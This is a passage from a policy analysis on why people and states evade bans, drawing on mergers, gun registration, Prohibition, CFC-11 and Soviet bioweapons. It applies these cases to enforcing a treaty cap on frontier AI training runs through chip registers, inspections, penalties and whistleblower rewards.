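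Stapp (2019) objects in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that the study doesn't show the extra mergers harmed competition. Later evidence makes it more likely that they did. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* reports that companies making unreported acquisitions earned higher stock-market returns than those making reported ones, and so did their competitors. If a merger only made a company more efficient, its competitors would usually suffer, so investors may have expected prices to rise across the industry. *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann) argues that small deals matter most in industries made up of many separate markets, such as dialysis.

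All of these companies were obeying the law. Buying a competitor without a required filing would be hard to conceal and would cost more than $18 million a year in fines, so the condition predicts that companies will file or find an exemption. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes evidence that companies also manipulate deals to escape review.

The line between avoidance and evasion isn't always clear. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, another AI chip maker, and agreed to hire its key employees, rather than buying the company. The companies filed no merger notice, apparently because of this structure. According to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), Senators Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia in March 2026 suggesting that the arrangement might have broken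 a rule against structuring deals to avoid notification.

### Why gun owners refused to fill in a form

After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a Connecticut school in December 2012, Connecticut and New York banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles. People who already owned one could keep it if they registered it. New York's police set up a simple online form, yet most owners in both states seem to have ignored the requirement.

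Nobody knows how many of these guns exist, so every compliance rate is a guess. The table shows how much the rate depends on the estimated number of guns.

| State and deadline | Registered | Estimated total | Implied compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1990 | About 7,000 guns | 300,000 guns | 2% |
| Connecticut, 2013 | About 50,000 guns | 115,000 to 372,000 guns | 13% to 43% |
| New York, 2014 | 44,485 guns | 250,000 to 1 million guns | 4% to 18% |
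| Illinois, start of 2024 | About 29,000 owners | Under 100,000 to 480,000 owners | 6% to at least 29% |

The estimates for Connecticut come from Haar (2014), *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*. The higher estimate is a trade association's count of rifles with large magazines. For the lower estimate, the association's spokesman took the 460,000 background checks on rifle buyers since 1998 and assumed that a quarter were for AR-15s, the best-known type of rifle the law covers. This method leaves out private sales and includes guns that owners later sold or moved out of the state, which they could do legally.

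The figure of one million guns in New York, which The Trace's *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (2015) attributes to the same association, is probably much too high. Spitzer (2020), in *The Toughest Gun Control Law In The Nation*, points out that the whole country had only about four or five million such guns, and that New York has one of the country's lowest rates of gun ownership. If New York had owned these guns in proportion to its population, its share of four million would have been about 250,000. Even of those 250,000, fewer than one in five would have been registered.

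WBEZ's *Illinois assault weapon registrations by the numbers* (2024) found that 1.2% of the state's licensed gun owners had registered. Most licensed owners probably had nothing to register. In a national poll, 20% of gun owners said they had an AR-15, which would mean 480,000 people in Illinois, but local experts put the number in the tens of thousands.

If r were only the time needed to fill in the form, the reporting condition would predict near-complete compliance, because failing to register was a felony in Connecticut and could be one in New York. But many owners expected to lose far more than time. Some told the Associated Press (2014) that registration would lead to an order to hand in their guns. Their fear had some basis, since New York already intended the guns to disappear eventually. According to CityLand's *Assault Rifles and The Impact of New York State’s SAFE Act* (2018),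 the owner of a registered gun could keep it for life but could not sell or leave it to anyone in the state.

The chance of punishment was also tiny. A Connecticut official told Connecticut Public (2014) that the state would not search for unregistered guns, and that an otherwise law-abiding owner probably wouldn't get a felony conviction for a first offense. In Illinois, more than 80 county sheriffs said they would not enforce the law. Suppose an owner has a $1,000 rifle and thinks there is a 10% chance that registering it will lead to its confiscation. The expected cost of registering is $100. If the chance of being caught with an unregistered rifle is one in a thousand, and the owner would pay $50,000 to avoid the consequences, the expected cost of not registering is only $50, so refusing is rational. If the owner thought the chance of confiscation was 5%, the two expected costs would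 be equal.

Owners who used their guns in public had more to fear from refusing to register them. One man who objected to New York's law told the Associated Press that he had registered his competition rifle anyway, because a police officer might find it in his car. If he had hidden the rifle, he would have lost much of its use, just as a company loses the revenue from a model it can't sell openly.

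This is still a weak test of the condition, because nobody measured r directly, and anyone can explain a refusal afterwards by assuming that the owner was frightened enough. Some owners refused mainly because they thought the law was unconstitutional or that their guns were none of the government's business, and they would probably have refused to register even with a guarantee against confiscation. Their personal norms made them more willing to break the law. The sheriffs may have strengthened those norms as well as lowering p. According to NYU Law's *Missing the Target*, a book on New York's law concludes that sheriffs' vows not to enforce it probably encouraged owners not to register.

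### Alcohol and the falling cost of evasion

From January 1920 to December 1933, the United States prohibited making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Illegal sales went unrecorded, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcohol-related illness. They estimated that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to between 60% and 70% of that level within several years. It barely changed right after repeal and took about another decade to recover fully.

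Each of these measures is an imperfect guide to how much people drank. Cirrhosis takes years to develop, police forces change how eagerly they arrest drunks, and badly made illegal spirits can kill people who drink no more than before. The Depression also left people with less money for alcohol around the time of repeal, which may explain why consumption didn't jump.

The prohibition condition predicts widespread evasion here. Many people valued alcohol far above any legal drink, a still cost little, and a small producer had a good chance of going unnoticed. Until 1929, the maximum penalty for a first offence of making or selling alcohol was a $1,000 fine or six months in jail. The condition can also explain the rise after the first years, if smugglers and illegal distillers became better at their work and k fell. Illegal alcohol remained expensive, which is probably much of the reason consumption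 stayed about a third below its old level.

### How scientists caught a banned gas

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used widely to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, so countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end production by 2010. Foam and old equipment leak it for decades, so scientists expected the amount in the air to fall slowly at first and then faster.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and about half as fast after that. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by half, which suggested a new source in the north. In Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial gases, and weather data showed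 that this air had come from eastern Asia.

Using a simple model of the atmosphere, Montzka and colleagues calculated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Changes in the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of that rise. Old foam was unlikely to explain the rest, because the share of its gas that escaped each year would have had to double in 15 years. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

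Rigby, Park and colleagues traced about 7,000 tonnes of CFC-11 emissions a year to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used measurements from South Korea and Japan, where readings rose whenever polluted air passed over the stations. These emissions explain 40–60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The measurements couldn't show which industry was responsible.

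Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, posed as buyers and heard from 18 factories in ten Chinese provinces that they used CFC-11 (*Blowing it*, 2018). Producers and traders said that it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. They also claimed that most Chinese foam makers used it, but 18 factories are too few to confirm this, and traders have reason to tell customers that the practice is common.

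The legal alternatives may have become less attractive just as the cheating began. HCFC-141b, a common substitute, also damages ozone and is being phased out. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, its reported production in developing countries peaked in 2013. If it then became scarcer, the value of the best legal alternative, V(B), would have fallen.

Factories that used CFC-11 saved only a little on each batch of foam, but that was enough because the gas was easy to hide and nobody seemed to be looking for it. After the scientists and investigators published their findings, Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the cheating began. The gas was still just as useful, so the rapid fall fits a large rise in p. But evaders had already been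 using the gas for more than five years when the first study appeared.

Publicity doesn't always work so quickly. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* found that eastern Asia's emissions of HFC-23, another industrial gas, fell by only about 30% from their 2018–2019 peak to 2023. Monitoring also has gaps. When global emissions of HCFC-141b rose after 2017, scientists could measure regional emissions only in places that produced about 30% of the world total, and they couldn't find the source.

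The ban on CFC-11 worked well despite the cheating. World emissions had peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, and the illegal increase was about 4% of that. Illegal production may have been considerably larger than the increase in emissions, because new foam retains much of its gas. Even so, most former producers and users had stopped. The prohibition condition can explain this, because acceptable substitutes existed for most uses and W(X) was seldom much higher than V(B).

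### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government could also disguise military laboratories as civilian institutes, which kept k low.

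In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments were suspicious but had no proof, and they learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the ban on biological weapons. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

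With p and L so low, the condition predicts that any state that wanted these weapons would cheat. The Soviet Union did. Secrecy must have reduced the programme's value somewhat, since a weapon nobody knows about can't deter an attack. But Soviet officials may also have suspected that the United States was cheating, which would have made obeying less attractive.

The programme employed tens of thousands of people, which seems to contradict the earlier calculation that a project with 100 employees would probably be exposed if each had a 1% chance of reporting it. If 30,000 people worked on the Soviet programme for 15 years and one revealed it, each person had about a one in 450,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. At that rate, a training run with 100 staff would have a 0.04% chance of exposure in two years. Soviet scientists lived in a police state and could rarely travel abroad, so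 the Soviet rate might apply to a government laboratory in a closed country but not to a company in California.

### What the conditions fail to explain

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, and most countries that joined the treaty seem to have obeyed it, even though they faced the same weak enforcement as the Soviet Union. The condition can explain their compliance only if they thought the weapons had little military value, and the main evidence that they thought so is that they gave the weapons up. As with the gun owners, a value inferred from behaviour can't be used to test a prediction about that same behaviour.

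People also obey some bans that almost nobody enforces. In 2016 Massachusetts announced that its ban on assault weapons covered many rifles that shops had been selling as legal copies. UC San Diego's *Many Firearm Sellers and Buyers Do Not Comply with Assault Weapons Bans* (2022) reports that sales rose by 560% within five days. But in 2017 sales were 64–66% lower than in comparable earlier periods, even though the study describes compliance by dealers and manufacturers as voluntary. Some buyers may have bought early, but the 1,349 extra sales in the rush seem too few to explain a fall that lasted into the next year. Licensed dealers with shops may obey a rule that they would ignore as private owners.

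The conditions were more reliable for predicting what would happen when one of their terms changed. Letters that raised the perceived chance of an audit made Danes report more income. Mergers between competitors increased when Congress removed the duty to disclose them, and illegal CFC-11 emissions fell soon after researchers exposed them. The conditions were less reliable for predicting how many people would obey in the first place, because that also depended on whether people accepted the rule.

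### How AI training differs

The Danish experiment suggests that a reporting rule works best when someone other than the developer also reports. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company is like a wage earner, because the cloud company knows how much computing power it sold. A developer that owns its data centres is more like a self-employed person, whose own figure may be the only one the authority receives. Even then, sales records from the few companies that make most AI chips provide a partial check. They can show that a developer had enough chips for a large run, but not what it did with them.

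Companies that train very large models are also few enough for inspectors to visit them all, which no police force could do with gun owners. Like the Massachusetts dealers, and unlike most private owners, these companies have a public business to protect. A developer that feared a later ban might still refuse to report, as many gun owners did, but it would have more to lose if caught and would need its employees, auditors and suppliers to stay quiet.

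Having few actors makes each violation more serious, though. Prohibition reduced drinking by about a third in its later years, and the ban on CFC-11 achieved most of its aim despite the illegal factories, but a ban on superintelligence might fail completely if a single developer broke it. We can learn from the historical cases whether a rule changed most people's behaviour, but little about whether a rule can stop everyone.

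Large fixed costs should make illegal training less common than illegal distilling was during Prohibition. A household could make alcohol, while a useful secret training run costs millions of dollars even under a low cap. These costs may fall over time. Smugglers and distillers appear to have made Prohibition cheaper to evade within a few years, and better methods of low-communication training could make secret runs cheaper too.

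Time matters even more for AI because a finished model can be copied. Closing an illegal CFC-11 plant stops it from producing the gas, but by the time an authority closes a secret training site, the developer may already have copies of the weights elsewhere. Running the model also takes far fewer chips at any one time than training it did. Suppose a secret model is worth $4.8 billion and the authority has a 40% chance of finding it. The threat of confiscation would add $1.9 billion to the expected penalty if the authority could seize every copy, but nothing if one copy survived and the developer could still use it freely.

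Scientists took more than five years to expose the new CFC-11 emissions, even though the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, which made it easier to detect. A secret training run leaves no such worldwide trace. Even the slow runs in Rahman's simulations finish within two years, so if detection took as long as it did for CFC-11, it would come years after the model was complete.

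## How can a ban be written so that evasion does not pay?

Lawmakers can try to make evading a ban unprofitable by making training runs more expensive to hide, finding more of the hidden runs, punishing evaders more harshly, or reducing what they gain. No government has yet enforced a ban on training runs, so the evidence for these measures comes from simulations, other fields and reasoning.

### Making secrecy more expensive

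MIRI's draft treaty originally required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The definition ignored memory, so an unregistered site could hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, which is what 16 H100s have. In Rahman's simulations, the memory limit cuts the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A secret developer then needs about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly 50% more.

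MIRI gives the same fivefold increase in sites but says the cost "nearly doubles" for frontier-scale models. It doesn't define that scale, so it may mean runs larger than 10^25 FLOP. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, used a modified version of Rahman's simulator with different assumptions. He estimated that the memory limit adds only about 15% to the number of sites at 10^25 FLOP but more than doubles it at 10^26. The limit makes large secret runs harder, but its effect on smaller ones is uncertain.

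Even a 50% increase in hardware cost would add only about $15 million to the $31 million bill for a secret run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that expected to gain $500 million would pay it. The extra sites could matter more, because somebody might notice the run at any of them. If every site had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance of exposure would be 26% with 30 sites and 78% with 150. With a $10 billion penalty, going from 30 sites to 150 would raise the expected penalty by more than $5 billion.

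### Finding more hidden runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that owners have hidden, and checking what registered chips are used for. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips reliably because so few companies can make them. If governments did, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the ban began.

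The search for hidden chips would be difficult. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million untraced. The $3.8 billion secret run in Rahman's simulations would need less than 2% of the untraced chips. Even a register of 99% of the world's chips would miss more than twice as many as that run needs, although the missing chips would probably belong to many different owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to be the first of the three tasks to become impossible as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

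Chips that reported their own location would make a register much stronger, but today's chips can't do this securely. Ansari cites an estimate that security features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. A register set up now would have to rely on sales records, inspections and owners' declarations.

Staff are another source of information. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied a random sample of well-known whistleblowers. At least 87% seem to have had moral motives, and money played a part for 27%, even though rewards were rarely available. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them. The sample includes only people who spoke up, so it can't be used to estimate how many stayed silent.

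The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward could make it very expensive for a secret developer to keep its employees quiet. If the penalty were $1 billion and the reward 10%, each employee could earn $100 million by reporting the run, and matching that offer for 100 employees would cost the developer $10 billion. But a share of the penalty is worth nothing if the company can't pay or if the punishment is prison, so a ban would need to offer a fixed reward from public funds.

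The MIRI treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum but no cash rewards. Scher and colleagues worry that governments would see such rewards as payments to betray one's country. Rewards are less controversial inside the United States, where the Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports of AI chips.

Whistleblowers may also be too slow. The continuing wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's cases lasted a median of three years, while the slowest secret runs in Rahman's simulations take two. Yet at least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, so an authority that followed up tips quickly might act sooner than these cases suggest.

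Inspectors could also search without a tip. Parshall estimates that a site with 16 H100s uses about as much electricity as 20 American homes, and that grid data could narrow the search to roughly 235,000 business premises. If inspectors visit a random share s of these and the secret run has n sites, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

To have a 95% chance of finding a run, inspectors would have to visit 26% of the premises if the run had 10 sites, but only 3% if it had 100. Larger runs are therefore easier to find. The table gives the number of inspections needed each year for a 95% chance of finding a run within two years.

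| Size of secret run (FLOP) | Main estimate for the smallest sites | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 21,000–24,000 | 37,000–40,000 |
| 10^26 | 1,200–2,800 | 5,600–7,400 |
| 10^27 | 10–280 | 460–900 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The lower figures in the main estimate include the memory limit, which helps inspectors by forcing the developer to use more sites. All the estimates assume that inspectors recognise a secret site when they visit it and that the authority can trust the electricity data. It could trust that data at home, but not in a rival country.

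Electricity companies have already found hidden loads of this size. Illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, and Parshall estimates that each site used roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The local utility compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

Deterrence may take far fewer inspections than the table suggests. Parshall notes that a rational developer evades only if

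p < gain / (gain + penalty),

assuming that a developer who is caught loses the gain as well. If it would gain $1 billion and the penalty is $10 billion, a 9% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. By Parshall's method, about 950 inspections a year would give a 10% chance of finding a run of 10^25 FLOP. But a developer that ignored those odds would still succeed nine times out of ten. If a single violation could be catastrophic, the authority needs something much closer to 95%.

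Between states, the MIRI treaty relies on challenge inspections, which one country can request at a suspicious site in another. Each country can be inspected at most 20 times a year, which is enough to follow up intelligence but not to replace a random search. Each inspection needs the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no country has ever requested one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

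Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and chip registers with location checks as highly effective against private evaders. Against states, Rahman rates the registers as moderately effective and the whistleblower programmes as weak. These are one researcher's judgments, but the weak rating for whistleblower programmes against states fits the Soviet weapons programme, which tens of thousands of people kept secret for years.

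### Penalties that give developers a reason to stop

A developer facing a flat penalty, like Stigler's thief, has no reason to keep its violation small. Suppose the authority finds 10% of secret runs and the penalty is always $10 billion. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer faces an expected penalty of $1 billion whether it uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP or 10^25.

Lawmakers could instead charge $1 billion for every 10^24 FLOP above the cap. The expected penalty would be $100 million for the smaller run and $900 million for the larger one, so the developer would have a strong reason to stop early. But a developer that stood to gain $150 million from the smaller run would now cheat, although the flat penalty would have deterred it. Adding a fixed charge of $1 billion would deter it. Lawmakers could apply the fixed charge only to deliberately hidden runs, to avoid ruining developers who merely miscounted.

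The penalty needs to rise most steeply between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, where secrecy is still cheap.

An amnesty can give developers that have already broken the rule a reason to confess. Suppose a developer is halfway through a secret run and would gain $1 billion by finishing, with a 30% chance of a $4 billion penalty. Continuing is worth −$200 million on average. If the developer stops quietly, the authority still has a 10% chance of learning about the run, so stopping is worth −$400 million on average. Confessing costs the full $4 billion. The developer therefore carries on, even though it wishes it had never started. If an amnesty let it confess and lose only the model and $30 million of chips, confessing would be its best choice.

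A permanent amnesty would also encourage developers to start secret runs, because they could confess whenever the risk grew too high. Lawmakers could limit this by offering amnesty only for a few months after the ban begins, or only to the first person or company to report a project. Competition authorities use the second rule against price-fixing cartels, so that each member worries that another will confess first. Employees who took part in a run should probably qualify too, since 20–33% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had been involved in the wrongdoing.

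Fines and dissolution have even less effect on a small company if it is likely to fail anyway. Take a start-up that would be worth $50 million if it survived but has an 80% chance of going bankrupt. Dissolving it destroys only $10 million of expected value, and with a 10% chance of discovery the expected loss is $1 million. The law could punish investors as well as threaten managers with prison, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover both. The government could also require a deposit from anyone who buys many chips and keep it if the chips go missing.

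### Leaving less to gain

The MIRI treaty would keep existing models in use, which makes a secret model less valuable, much as legal substitutes made illegal CFC-11 less valuable. It would also let owners keep their chips if they were in monitored facilities. The treaty's technical body could approve runs above the cap for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Each exemption leaves fewer developers with a reason to cheat, but gives inspectors another kind of large run to check.

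Governments could also share the benefits of AI with those who comply. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure if they join, and denying chips to those that don't. This encourages countries to sign but does less to stop them cheating, because a country that cheats secretly keeps the benefits until someone catches it. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the risk of losing a benefit worth $1 billion adds only $100 million to the expected penalty. Good AI models that are legal to use work better, because they make a secret model less useful even if nobody ever finds it.

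Better training methods would undermine a cap. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in a little over four years. If efficiency grows by 50% a year instead, the same reduction would take more than 11 years. In Rahman's simulations, the hardware for a secret run costs $3.8 billion at 10^26 FLOP and $1.6 million at 10^24. Legal runs would also improve, so a developer might have no more reason to cheat than before, but the cap would no longer prevent the models it was meant to prevent.

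The MIRI treaty's research restrictions are meant to stop such progress, but would still allow work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. A research ban is much easier to evade than a cap on training. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s are half the treaty's registration limit, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

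Secrecy takes away much of what researchers want. They can't publish a secret result, build a career on it or easily raise money for it. Many ideas that work in small experiments also fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to test them on enough chips to attract attention. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate could be far too optimistic if AI systems take over most research, since they are easy to copy and easier to hide than human researchers.

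### Liberty and lost benefits

Many of these measures would affect people who don't intend to train a large model. Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers who used a lot of power, to help them find cannabis growers, and a civil liberties group sued. A national search for hidden chips would involve much more of this, though Parshall points out that American law protects businesses from searches less than it protects homes. Scher's list of ways to verify a research ban includes interviews, monitoring software on researchers' computers and lie detectors, though Scher says some of the methods may prove undesirable.

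Research restrictions also limit what people may teach and publish. The United States already treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Its courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse its power to track researchers and control data centres, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because without a ban perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, international oversight and public reporting as safeguards. But someone who doubts that superintelligence is close, or that it would give its owners so much power, has little reason to accept the surveillance.

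The same is true of the lost benefits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The exemptions for particular applications would save some of the benefits, but not those that require a more capable general model.

These objections also affect whether a ban would work. Most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker describe acted because they thought something was wrong. If AI engineers regarded the ban as oppressive, fewer would report a secret run and more would be willing to join one. A harsher ban could therefore make secret runs less likely to be discovered.

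### Reporting first, then a ban

Scher and colleagues describe one way governments might reach a ban gradually. They present it as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration, start tracking chips and make limited disclosures |
| 2 | Notify each other of large training runs and disclose the location and capacity of data centres |
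| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways to verify them |
| 4 | Put the ban into force with other countries |
| 5 | Work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous |
| 6 | Build it safely |

The early stages make the later ban easier to enforce, because inspectors would already know where most chips were. But developers would also see that a ban may be coming, which gives them a reason to keep some chips off the register, just as many gun owners refused to register their rifles.

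Suppose unregistered chips would let a developer gain $500 million by evading a ban. If the developer thinks a ban has a 10% chance of happening, keeping the chips off the register is worth $50 million on average. If the government announces a ban before it has registered the chips, keeping them off is worth almost $500 million. Governments should therefore set up the register while a ban still seems unlikely. A developer that hid chips that early would also have to leave them idle or use them in secret for longer, and AI chips are useful for only a few years.

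An early register needs a purpose of its own, since few legislators would create one just to prepare for a ban they don't yet support. Export controls provide such a purpose, because the United States restricts sales of AI chips to China and needs to know whether buyers elsewhere pass them on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks on exported chips would improve enforcement now and test methods that a later international agreement could use.

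Sellers, rather than owners, should do most of the reporting, as employers do for Danish wage earners. Scher and colleagues would use sales records from the previous few years, so a developer that hid chips after the announcement would have to explain where they went. It couldn't just say they had broken, because the treaty counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

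Once governments announce a ban, they should count the chips as fast as possible. Scher and colleagues suggest finding all clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within 10 days and those above 100 within 100 days. Finding the smallest clusters the treaty covers could take two years, although its text requires countries to register all of them within 120 days. Scher and colleagues admit that registering clusters in stages gives states more opportunity to hide chips. Starting with the largest would still secure most of the world's AI computing power quickly, because most chips are in relatively few places.

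Owners will also be more willing to register if they don't expect to lose their chips. A government can promise never to use the register for confiscation, but a later government can break that promise. A promise of compensation is more credible, at least in the United States, where the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips from owners, or letting owners keep using them in monitored facilities with subsidised electricity. At 2025 prices, buying 1% of the world's frontier chips would cost roughly $6 billion. Compensation would satisfy owners who mainly want their money back, but not those who are keeping chips to break the ban.
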